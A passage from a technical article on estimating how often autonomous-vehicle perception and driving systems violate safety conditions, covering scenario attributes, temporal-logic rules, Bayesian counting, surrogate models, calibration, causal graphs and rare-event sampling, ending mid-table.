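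On average, the tree needed 11 conditions to separate a failure from the training images. With so many conditions and only 72 classes to explain, some branches probably describe coincidences, and Toledo does not report testing the tree on new failures. The branches are best treated as hypotheses, which an engineer could test by rebuilding the scene with the truck, then removing the truck and checking whether the steering error disappears.

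In the simulator, Toledo took the graphs from CARLA's internal state, which includes pedestrians completely hidden behind a truck. On the road, software has to build the graph from camera images. He checked 15 graphs that an existing tool, RoadScene2Vec, had built from real images. Nine were correct, one had a single error and five had several. Estimating exposure from such graphs would put many encounters in the wrong class.

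### Features learned by a network

A neural network can also learn the features. Mühlenstädt and Bause train one to convert each scene graph into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar scenes have similar vectors. Engineers can then look for clusters of scenes and outliers without naming the clusters or fixing the number of road users in advance.

The clusters also have no names, so if cluster 17 has a high violation probability, engineers have to study examples from it before they can decide what to test. Anything the graph omits, such as the position of the sun, is missing from the vector too. A network that worked from raw images could detect glare, but it might also group scenes by the colour of the buildings. If the features come from the driving network itself, retraining changes them, and the old exposure figures no longer match the new classes.

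### Letting test results choose the attributes

Engineers can use test results to shorten a long list of attributes. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, did this for the Apollo autopilot, using 28,946 simulated scenarios. In 12,930 of them, the car collided or violated a safety distance.

The researchers began with 61 features of the car, other road users, the road, weather and light. They removed features that nearly duplicated another or correlated only very weakly with the outcome. Then they clustered the remaining features by how closely they correlated with each other and formed every possible set with one feature from each cluster. They compressed each set to two dimensions, trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict the outcome from those two numbers, and kept the set that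 gave the lowest error.

The ten remaining features included the car's speed and braking, the traffic light, the presence of a pedestrian, the number of other vehicles and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A random forest using these ten reached an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for randomly chosen features. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe scenarios found, and 1 is perfect.) A second experiment, on lane keeping, reduced 15 road features to three: the median angle of the turns, the number of right turns and the length of the road. The F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for random features, even though the test roads came from a different generator than the training roads.

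Neelofar and Aleti found that some features mattered mainly in combination. Hard braking tended to go with unsafe outcomes when the traffic light was green or absent, but not when it was red. They suggest that vehicles behind the car have already slowed down for a red light but are otherwise moving at full speed. Their procedure could miss other combinations like this. If an attribute increases the danger in one setting and reduces it in another, the two effects can cancel out, and the correlation filter would remove the attribute before the random forests could use it in combination with others.

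The braking feature may also be unsuitable for defining a scenario class. Neelofar and Aleti list it as the initial braking force but interpret high values as sudden braking by the car. If the feature records the car's reaction, nobody can know its value before the test.

None of the ten features describes weather or light, although the original list included rain, fog, wetness and time of day. This result applies to Apollo in those simulated tests and does not show that darkness is harmless to a system that drives by camera.

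Good prediction scores on such a test suite do not show how probable a violation is either. About 45% of the suite's scenarios were unsafe, whereas class C has one collision in 5,000 encounters. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 10% of the safe encounters would raise about 500 false alarms per collision.

### What counts as a violation

A collision is the simplest violation to define, but it is so rare that estimating its probability takes a lot of testing. Cars break a minimum gap or a minimum time to collision far more often. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives two seconds. A car can break one of these minimums without breaking the other. If it follows five metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 25 m/s, it breaks any sensible minimum gap, but its time to collision is infinite because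 the gap is not closing.

Near misses can also be poor predictors of collisions. Suppose a car drives for a million hours and passes within a metre of a pedestrian 1,000 times in narrow streets, moving slowly with a clear view, and never hits anyone. It also comes within a metre ten times because it noticed a pedestrian late, and five of those encounters end in a collision. If a new version halves the close passes in narrow streets, gap violations fall from 1,010 to 510, but the number of collisions stays at five. Before using a small gap as the violation, engineers should check how often it leads to a collision in each class.

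Traffic rules provide another set of conditions. Toledo writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Once a new stop sign controls the car's lane, his stop-sign rule requires the car to stop before passing it. This approach can fully express 87 of the 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to automated vehicles.

Most of the other sections require a program to track a particular vehicle over time. For example, a car might be too close to a van and then, after changing lanes, too close to another car. It has not followed either vehicle, but Toledo's notation cannot express the difference between this and following one vehicle throughout. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) solves this by keeping a symbol attached to the same vehicle, which raises the number of expressible sections to 110.

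Neither notation can remove the vagueness of the law. Virginia forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", so Toledo had to choose specific distances, four and seven metres. Such choices affect the violation probability.

In both works, the car either breaks a rule or does not. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, gives a signed margin instead, which is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule that a gap $g(t)$ must always be at least $g_{\min}$, the margin is

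$$\rho = \min_t \left[g(t) - g_{\min}\right]$$

If the gap must always be at least 1 metre and it measures 6.0, 2.4, 0.7 and 3.1 metres at four successive moments, the margin is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 metres. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two margins, and "or" takes the higher.

The margin distinguishes a car that kept the rule by two centimetres from one that kept it by two metres. It also makes a buffer easy to add. *Scene Flow Specifications* gives the example of replacing "do not cross into the opposing lane" with "do not come within 25cm" of that lane, which amounts to requiring a margin of at least 0.25 metres on the original rule.

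If a rule combines a distance with a speed, defining its margin requires choosing how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second. A margin based on the gap is the same for a collision at 2 m/s as for one at 20 m/s, so the loss has to account for the difference in harm.

### Component errors and vehicle violations

If a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian waiting at a bus stop who never enters the road, the network has made an error, but the vehicle has not violated a condition about collisions or gaps. Herd and colleagues would count the missed detection as a failure because they estimate the reliability of individual components. They leave combining several components to future work and consider a complete statistical model of a whole vehicle infeasible.

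A vehicle can also crash after correctly detecting an object. *Scene Flow Specifications* describes a collision between a Cruise automated car and a fire truck. According to the company, the car identified the truck almost immediately but had difficulty predicting its path, because the truck was driving in the oncoming lane to get around a red light.

In class C, for instance, the detector might miss the pedestrian for a dangerous length of time in 1% of encounters, and 1.5% of those might end in a collision, which gives a probability of 0.00015. The remaining 0.00005 of the class's violation probability would come from bad predictions or plans after a correct detection. Using the detector's 1% error rate as the violation probability would overstate the risk by a factor of 50, and a perfect detector would still leave a quarter of the collisions.

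Toledo's steering failures are also component errors. He set the threshold at 5° because he estimated that a car that far off course at 25 mph would be in the opposing lane within a second. In a moving car, however, the network would receive new images during that second and could correct its steering. The threshold also excludes smaller errors that compound into a crash.

### Crashes that the vehicle could not avoid

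If the condition is "no collision", a crash is a violation even when it is another driver's fault or impossible to avoid. Such crashes are worth recording separately, because retraining can prevent only those that the vehicle could have avoided.

Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, count safe paths to find when a car had to act to avoid a collision. They compute every position on a half-metre grid that the car could reach in the next half-second, given its limits on steering and acceleration. They discard positions that are off the road or in collision with another vehicle, and repeat the calculation from those that remain. If no path remains at the end, they start again from half a second earlier. The latest start with a safe path is the time by which the car had to act. An ideal car could have avoided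 more than 90% of the collisions they generated by acting about two seconds beforehand.

Whether a crash was avoidable depends on how long before the impact the analysis starts. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The car needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 7.5 metres from 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, it could not have avoided the collision by braking once the pedestrian appeared, but it could have avoided it by approaching more slowly.

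The calculation also assumes more knowledge than a real car has. For a pedestrian behind a parked van, as in class D, it may show that the car could have braked two seconds earlier, when its sensors could not yet detect the pedestrian. The faster version that Ghodsi and colleagues prefer also keeps other road users on fixed paths, although a real driver might brake or swerve.

### Attributes that nobody listed

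Whether a network fails may depend on an attribute that nobody thought to list. Engineers cannot rule this out in advance, but they can look for signs of it in their results. If every encounter in a class is independent and has the same violation probability $p$, the number of violations in groups of $n$ encounters should have a variance of $np(1-p)$. A much larger variance suggests that the groups differ in something not on the list.

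Suppose engineers record 40,000 daytime crossings and define a violation as a gap below one metre, since collisions would be too rare. They sort the crossings by street and hour into 40 groups of 1,000. They find about five violations in each of 38 groups and about 100 in each of the other two, for an overall rate of just under 1%. If every crossing had the same probability of a violation, the variance of the counts between groups would be about 10, but here it is over 400. Both groups with high counts were recorded at eight in the morning on east-facing streets, so the engineers have a reason to suspect low sun. They can test this by repeating the crossings in simulation with the sun in different positions, provided the simulator reproduces glare.

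An unlisted attribute shows up in the variance only when encounters in the same group tend to share it. If the engineers had grouped the same 40,000 crossings at random, every group would have had about ten violations and the variance would have looked normal. Street, hour, vehicle and date are useful for grouping because they are easy to record and many other conditions change with them.

Repeated simulation runs can show whether it is worth searching for a missing attribute. If one crossing fails on nearly every run and another with the same listed attributes almost never does, some describable difference between them probably matters. If both fail on a similar fraction of runs, the failures are more likely due to randomness within each run.

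These checks cannot reveal a condition that never occurred in the data, or one that affected every group equally. For example, if every camera in the fleet had the same faulty lens coating, the counts would be consistent across groups, and their variance would not reveal the fault.

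## Estimating the probability of a violation from scenario attributes

Once engineers have chosen the attributes and defined a violation, the simplest way to estimate the probability of a violation in a scenario class is to run tests in that class and count the violations. This works for a few broad classes with many tests each. With many attributes, most classes get no tests, so engineers need a model that uses results from some classes to predict the probability in others.

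### Counting within a class

Suppose that engineers draw $n$ test scenarios from a class as the vehicle would meet them, and that each test independently has probability $p$ of ending in a violation. The probability of exactly $k$ violations is then binomial:

$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Read as a function of $p$ for the observed $k$, this is the likelihood. A Bayesian estimate combines it with a prior, which describes what the engineers believed about $p$ before testing. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, because the result after testing is another Beta distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$. Its mean is

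$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Setting $a=b=1$ treats every value of $p$ as equally plausible beforehand. With no violations, the mean is then $1/(n+2)$, the formula that Haensel and colleagues use.

In the worked example, suppose a team runs 100,000 simulated daytime crossings (class B) and 5,000 night crossings (class C), and sees one collision in each class. The pooled rate is 2 in 105,000, or 0.000019. The rate in class C alone is 0.0002, about ten times as high. For class C's 50,000 encounters, the pooled rate would give an estimate of 0.14 serious injuries per million hours, compared with 1.5 using the class C rate.

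However, one collision is weak evidence. The standard 95% interval for class C runs from about 0.000005 to 0.0011, or from 0.04 to about 8 injuries per million hours. If the true probability were at the lower end, 5,000 tests would have a 2.5% chance of producing any collision. If it were at the upper end, they would have a 2.5% chance of producing one or none. The data also do not firmly establish that night crossings are more dangerous. If both classes had the same violation probability, there would be a 9% chance that at least one of the two collisions fell among the night tests.

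The prior matters too when violations are this few. With $a=b=1$, the mean for class C is 0.0004, twice the observed rate, and the 95% interval starts at about 0.00005 instead of 0.000005. The upper end stays at 0.0011. (How many tests it takes to narrow such an interval is a separate problem, which is worst for very rare violations.)

### CUBICS: counting for a perception component

Herd and colleagues build their CUBICS method on this kind of counting. For each situation, such as rain at night, they record $r$ successes and $s$ failures of one component and convert them into three numbers that add up to one:

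$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The estimated probability of success is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which is the Beta mean with $a=b=1$. Replacing the half with another fraction gives a more pessimistic or optimistic starting point. Each situation's result is called a conditional guarantee, although it is only an estimate with a stated uncertainty.

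The method first divides any uncertain observations between situations, as described earlier. It then weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs and adds the results to get a total for the component.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a YOLOv12 object detector, using the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of annotated driving photographs. They counted each person the detector found as a success and each person it missed as a failure.

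| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure fits clear days well but fog at dawn or dusk poorly. However, the fog estimate comes from 22 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. If some of those people appeared in the same image, their outcomes were not independent, and even this interval is too narrow.

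The weighted total was 0.653, the same as the pooled figure, because the weights came from the same images. Its uncertainty was 21 times larger because it included uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. The total would change only if engineers used weights from another place, such as a city with more fog.

These misses are component failures rather than crashes, so the 35% miss rate is far from the vehicle's probability of hitting a pedestrian. The count also gives a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one directly ahead.

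The method also depends on correct labels. It recovered the true failure rates in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, but the situation was always known, so the simulation did not test how the method divides uncertain evidence. Herd and colleagues then moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations. The estimate for foggy dawn was sensitive to small amounts because foggy dawn had only 22 people, while 1% of the clear-day evidence is about 42. Adding those 42 would raise the estimate from 0.25 to about 0.51.

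By the formula above, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03 at the same time, so the estimate would look better supported as it became more wrong. (Herd and colleagues report that mislabelling increases the uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.)

### Why counting breaks down

Ten attributes with four values each make $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 classes. A million tests spread evenly over them would average less than one per class, so the weighted total would mostly reflect the prior. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest models that share information across situations.

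Counting treats a crossing in light rain and the same crossing in slightly heavier rain as unrelated. Regression avoids this by assuming that the violation probability follows a pattern across the attributes. Logistic regression is the simplest common version:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

The $x$ values are the attributes, and the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that make the observed test results most probable. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps $p$ between 0 and 1 whatever the coefficients are. With ten attributes of four values each, the model has 31 coefficients, one for the baseline and three for each attribute.

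If the baseline is the daytime rate of 0.00001, a coefficient of 3.0 for night multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the rate to 0.0002. A coefficient of 1.1 for rain multiplies the odds by three, so the model predicts a rate of 0.0006 for a rainy night, even if nobody has tested the vehicle in those conditions.

That prediction assumes that rain has the same effect on the odds at night as during the day. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where wet roads were dangerous only at night. Even with unlimited data, logistic regression without a term for that combination would predict a violation probability of about 0.00033 for wet roads at night, instead of 0.001.

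Engineers can add an interaction term, $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$, which applies only when both conditions hold. It is useful for conditions that hamper the sensors together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a run in the CARLA simulator in which heavy rain, clouds and a vehicle that partly blocked the view severely degraded perception. To tell whether the combination was worse than the separate effects would predict, engineers would also need runs with only the rain and runs with only the obstruction. Including every pair among ten four-valued attributes adds 405 coefficients, still far fewer than the roughly one million classes those attributes define.

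Regression reduces the number of tests needed, but two collisions are still too few to determine 31 coefficients. If no test in fog happened to end in a collision, the best-fitting coefficient for fog is minus infinity, so the estimated probability of a violation in fog is zero. A prior that pulls coefficients towards zero prevents this absurd result, but the estimate for fog then depends heavily on the prior.

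### Surrogate models

Logistic regression is one kind of surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of scenarios not yet run with little computation. More flexible surrogates usually predict a margin, such as the smallest gap during the encounter, so they can learn even when every test passes.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins. Engineers express this with a covariance function, commonly

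$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ sets how much the margins vary and $\ell$ how quickly the similarity fades. If $\ell$ is 0.5 m/s for a pedestrian's walking speed, the margins at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s have a correlation of 0.61, and those at 1.0 and 2.5 m/s a correlation of 0.01. The prediction for a new scenario is a combination of the tested margins in which similar scenarios generally count most, together with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the tests.

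If the predicted gap is 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model gives a 16% probability that the gap is below 1 metre. The standard deviation may reflect a lack of tests on similar scenarios, so the car would not necessarily break the condition in 16% of such encounters. In a simulation with no randomness, one more run would show whether it does. Engineers therefore need to separate what they don't know about a scenario from how much its outcome varies.

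Gaussian processes also become slow with many tests, because the computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of tests. They can smooth over abrupt changes in outcome too. Li and colleagues found autopilots that passed a harder case and failed an easier one, so a scenario between two passed tests is not always safe.

A neural surrogate, a small network that maps attributes to a margin, copes better with large numbers of tests and complicated interactions. It has no built-in measure of its own error, but engineers can attach a statistical guarantee to it:

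1. They fit the surrogate $f$, then draw $K$ new scenarios at random and run them in the simulator.
2. They record the largest difference $\lambda$ between the predicted and actual margins.
3. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all scenarios had a larger error than $\lambda$, the chance of missing all of these in $K$ draws would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, 688 draws push that chance below 0.1%.
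4. They check whether $f(x)-\lambda$ stays above the required gap for every $x$ in the range. For a small network made of simple piecewise linear units, a solver can establish this mathematically.

If the check succeeds, the engineers can claim with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the scenarios violate the condition. If it fails, they can split the range of the most influential attribute in half and fit a separate surrogate to each half. Suppose the surrogate predicts gaps of at least 1.5 metres but has a $\lambda$ of 2 metres, so the engineers can't use it to guarantee any gap. After a split by the height of the sun, $\lambda$ might fall to 0.4 metres for a high sun and stay at 1.8 for a low one. The engineers could then guarantee a gap of at least 1.1 metres in all but 1% of the high-sun scenarios. Repeated splits divide the parameter space into regions where the surrogate supports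 the claim, regions where no test failed but the surrogate is too inaccurate, and regions with known violations.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a 1% bound is 50 times the violation probability of class C. The 688 random tests, if they all pass, also support the same bound without a surrogate. The surrogate adds a map of where the margins are small.

The 1% is also a share of the distribution from which the engineers drew the tests. They often draw each parameter uniformly, which makes dense fog as common as clear air. Suppose clear weather makes up 5% of the tested range but 80% of actual driving. If the failures in 1% of the range all occurred in clear weather, they could cover a fifth of the clear-weather scenarios, and so 16% of encounters on the road.

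### From perception errors to vehicle errors

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often a network's perception errors lead to an error by the whole vehicle. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state.

Their main case is an aeroplane on a taxiway. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centreline and in which direction it is pointing. An error at vehicle level means straying too far from the centreline. The calculation has four steps:

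1. For each lighting condition $e$, they run the network on labelled images and count how often true state $s$ produces estimate $y$. Dividing by the row total gives a probability, $\alpha_e(y \mid s)$.
2. The controller turns each estimate into a steering command, and a model of the plane's motion turns the command into a next state.
3. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $\alpha_e(y \mid s)$ over all the estimates $y$ that lead to $s'$.
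4. They repeat the transition for a fixed number of steps. The plane cannot leave the error state, so the probability of being there at the end is the probability of an error at any time.

TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. In dark images where the plane was centred and straight, it reported the same wrong heading 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

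The vehicle-level results below cover two stretches of 20 steps each. They are worst-case results for a plane that is at least 90% likely to start centred and straight.

| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images for both | 0.307 |

The pooled model overstates the error probability in bright conditions by a factor of ten and puts the probability in dark conditions at just over half its actual value. The order of the bright and dark stretches also matters, probably because a plane that has drifted in the dark can still go astray after the light returns.

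The method handles this by storing, for each stretch, the error probability from each starting state and the probability of ending in each state. Watson and colleagues illustrate it with two states whose error probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 per stretch. A system that starts in the more dangerous state has a 60% chance of staying there and a 20% chance of moving to the other, so the probability of an error over two stretches is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Treating the stretches as independent would give 0.36.

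They also derive an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the order of light and dark stretches is unknown. For suitable starting conditions, the bound after $k$ stretches is $1-(1-0.306)^k$. This is 52% after two stretches and 97% after ten, so the bound soon gives little information.

The other case is a simulated model race car with a laser scanner. When the car started from a good position, its error probability was 0.069 on a track with four right turns and 0.338 on a track with four left turns. Neither case involves ordinary traffic, where the states would have to include other road users, making the number of states grow very quickly.

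A more basic problem for road use is that the chain draws a new perception error independently at every step. If a detector misreads 10% of images independently, the probability of five misreadings in a row is one in 100,000. If glare causes the errors and lasts for all five images, that probability can be close to 10%. Crashes often result from long runs of errors, so the independence assumption could badly understate the risk. Adding glare to the state would help if engineers know that glare matters.

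### Predicting a collision while driving

A vehicle can also estimate its danger as it drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a small network trained to predict whether an end-to-end planner's chosen path will lead to a collision. Its inputs are the planner's internal vectors for the planned path and for each nearby road user. The better version also uses the distances between the planned path and the other road users' predicted paths. Training RiskMonitor does not change the planner.

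They tested it on four planners using nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives. They counted a plan as a "collision" if its path came within 1 metre of where another road user actually went over the next three seconds. Between 7% and 8% of the plans met this definition, but this is not a crash rate because the car did not carry out the plans.

The better version ranked a randomly chosen colliding plan above a randomly chosen safe one about 90% of the time. When the alarm was set to catch half of the colliding plans, between 47% and 63% of alarms were correct. Xiong and colleagues also grouped consecutive alarms into events. The monitor caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds.

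It did better as a trigger for emergency braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous situations. The collision rate of one planner, UniAD, fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that compared the planned and predicted paths reduced it to 33.3%. Since every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, these tests could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

Unlike a scenario-based estimate, RiskMonitor can respond to details of the particular pedestrian ahead that no attribute list contains. But its inputs exist only after the planner has processed the scene, so engineers cannot use it to look up the violation probability for "night, rain, pedestrian" before the vehicle drives in those conditions. It also relies partly on the planner's perception, which can miss objects. In the nuScenes test, between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner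 had not detected.

The monitor's scores also can't be read directly as probabilities. Xiong and colleagues trained four copies of the monitor, each on all the colliding plans and a quarter of the safe ones. If 8% of the original plans collided, about 26% of the plans in each copy's training data did. They also used a training objective that gives extra weight to difficult examples. Both choices can help the monitor rank plans, but they don't make a score of 0.2 mean a 20% chance of a collision.

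### Calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the scenarios to which it assigns probability $p$ end in a violation. Ranking tests cannot establish calibration, because dividing a calibrated model's predictions by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but make the estimated risk 100 times too low.

The usual way to check the predicted probabilities is to sort new tests by them, divide the tests into equal-sized groups, and compare the predicted and observed violation rates in each group. When violations are rare, most of these groups contain none, so it is better to form groups with the same expected number of violations, even if one then has thousands of tests and another has millions.

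Suppose a model predicts ten collisions in 50,000 new night crossings, an average probability of 0.0002 per crossing. If the model is right, the observed number will be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time. Observing 30 collisions would refute the model, but we couldn't tell from 13 whether the true rate is 0.0002 or 0.0003.

The predicted total can also be correct because errors cancel out. For example, the model might predict five collisions on dry roads and five on wet roads, when all ten happen on wet roads. The total is correct, but if the dry-road prediction were right, the chance of seeing no collisions there would be only 0.7%, so the engineers should suspect that the model misestimates the effect of rain.

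Calibration within each class matters because each class has its own loss. If tests of classes B and C occur in the same proportions as on the road, assigning every crossing the average probability of 0.000031 is perfectly calibrated overall. But that average is three times the true probability by day and a sixth of it at night, so the estimated risk is 1.5 serious injuries per million hours instead of 1.9. Engineers should therefore check calibration within the classes that contribute most to the risk.

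A milder condition, such as a gap below 1 metre, would yield more violations for the check, but the check would then test only the model's predictions of small gaps.

Some miscalibration comes from how the engineers sampled the training data and is easy to correct. If they trained a logistic regression on every violation but only a random one in 100 safe runs, its predicted odds of a violation are 100 times too high. A prediction of 0.02 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.0002. Subtracting $\log 100$ from $\beta_0$ corrects every prediction. This does not work if they chose safe runs that were nearly unsafe, because the distortion then differs between scenarios.

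### Prediction and cause

An attribute can predict violations without causing them. Suppose that glare, from headlights or a low sun, causes every collision in classes B and C. The violation probability is 0.001 with glare and zero without it, and glare occurs in 1% of daytime crossings and 20% of night crossings. The violation probabilities are then 0.00001 by day and 0.0002 at night, as in the worked example, even though darkness itself causes no collisions.

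Night is still a useful attribute for estimating risk on the same roads. As with low sun in the earlier example, the estimate will be wrong on roads where glare is more or less common. Engineers who mistook night for the cause could also waste effort trying to fix the network with dark images that have no glare.

If engineers can record glare, they can add it to the regression, and the coefficient for night should shrink towards zero. In a realistic simulator, they can measure the effect of glare directly by running the same crossing with the headlights on and off.

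With road data, they have to adjust for conditions that affect both glare and violations. Suppose, in a separate example, that wet roads reflect headlights and also lengthen braking distances. With glare, the violation probability is 0.002 on wet roads and 0.0005 on dry ones. If 60% of the crossings with glare are on wet roads, the observed probability with glare is 0.0014. But only 20% of all crossings are on wet roads, so if glare occurred everywhere, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0008. The general formula is

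$$P(V \mid do(g)) = \sum_z P(V \mid g, z)\,P(z)$$

where $V$ is a violation, $z$ is the state of the road and $do(g)$ means that someone sets the glare to $g$ instead of merely observing it.

A causal Bayesian network is a graph in which each arrow represents a direct causal influence, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. It helps engineers choose which variables to adjust for, and it can also reduce the amount of data needed. If only three of ten four-valued attributes directly affect violations, the violation table has 64 entries instead of about a million.

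Zhao, Yu and Du (2024), in *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks*, built a causal graph from more than 300,000 crash records from Maryland. Experts required some arrows, such as one from time of day to light, and ruled out others. The researchers then used search algorithms and statistical tests to propose the rest, such as one from weather to road surface. Their program used the graph and common combinations of crash conditions to generate 89 high-risk scenarios from five starting ones.

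Zhao, Yu and Du tested the graph by altering the analysis. Adding a random common cause changed one estimated effect only slightly, from 1,854 to 1,801. Replacing a supposed cause with a random variable reduced another from 1,633 to −211, which was compatible with zero (p = 0.421), as it should be. The paper describes the p-values as close to 0 and treats that as reassuring, but the reported values are 0.421 and 0.231. Zhao, Yu and Du acknowledge that passing such checks does not confirm that the graph is correct. The checks could all succeed even if the graph omitted an important common cause.

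Crash records also leave out the journeys that ended safely, so they can't be used on their own to estimate how likely a car is to crash in the rain, even if they record how often it was raining when cars crashed. Looking only at crashes can also create false associations. Suppose that 10% of roads are icy, 10% of drivers are drunk, the two are independent, and a crash happens whenever at least one is true. Then 10% of the drivers who crash on icy roads are drunk, compared with all of those who crash on other roads. Ice and drunk driving would be negatively correlated in the crash records, even though they are independent across all journeys. Also, most of the drivers in such records are presumably human, and a neural network may crash for different reasons.

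*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) models the vehicle's sensors instead. Its network links conditions in a scene to perception limitations, and causal inference identifies which conditions contribute most. For a laser scanner, these conditions may include reflections, weather and the state of the road. The model covers only known triggering conditions, so if nobody has identified glare as one, it may attribute failures caused by glare to nighttime.

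## Measuring rare violations and trusting the simulator

After 5,000 simulated night crossings with one collision, the 95% interval for class C's violation probability ran from 0.000005 to 0.0011, a factor of more than 200. Engineers can narrow the interval by running many more tests, or by testing dangerous scenarios more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Both approaches usually rely on simulation, because a fleet would take too long to meet enough night crossings and staging real ones could kill a pedestrian. The resulting estimate describes violations in the simulator, and the probability on the road may differ.

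### The rule of three

Suppose that a team runs $n$ tests in a class and none ends in a violation. If each test independently has a violation probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which is the binomial formula with $k=0$. The team can then ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record became implausible. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

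The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. This gives the "rule of three": $n$ tests without a violation support a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on the violation probability. For the four classes of the worked example, it gives these numbers:

| Class | Upper bound to demonstrate | Tests without a collision | Driving hours to meet that many |
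|---|---|---|---|
| A: lead vehicle brakes, day | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| B: pedestrian crosses, day | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| C: pedestrian crosses, night | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| D: pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, night | 0.01 | 300 | 1,500,000 |

Class D needs only 300 tests, but a fleet would have to drive 1.5 million hours to meet 300 such pedestrians. Class A also needs 1.5 million hours, even though the vehicle meets it twice an hour, because both classes produce two collisions per million hours.

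A vehicle's violation probability has to be considerably lower than the bound for the vehicle to have a good chance of meeting it. If class C's violation probability is 0.0002, the 15,000 tests will produce three collisions on average and have only a 5% chance of producing none. A vehicle with a tenth of that probability has a 74% chance of no collisions. If one collision occurs, the team needs about 23,700 tests in total to support the same bound.

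The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they all use the same version of the driving system, and that scenarios are sampled as often as the vehicle would meet them on the road. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates can break the assumption of a constant failure probability. Strictly speaking, a team that retrains its network every week would have to restart the 15,000 tests each time.

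An upper bound is enough to show that a class is safe, but comparing the risks of different classes requires estimates. With $N$ plain random tests, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

For class C, 10,000 tests give a relative standard error of 71%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 500,000 tests. The same precision for class A takes 100 million tests, or about 32 years of simulated driving at ten seconds per test.

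### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and giving each result a smaller weight. If $Op(x)$ is the operational distribution within the class and $q(x)$ is the distribution from which the engineers draw their tests, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i)$$

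where $I(x_i)$ is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A scenario that is 50 times as common in the tests as on the road counts for one-fiftieth. On average, the weights cancel the distortion exactly, provided that $q(x)$ is above zero for every scenario that can end in a violation.

Suppose that in 1% of night crossings the pedestrian steps out with only a short gap to the car, and that these crossings end in a collision with probability 0.02. Assume for now that the rest never do. The violation probability for class C is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, as before. A team runs 10,000 tests, half of them with short gaps:

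| Crossings | Share on the road | Share of the tests | Weight |
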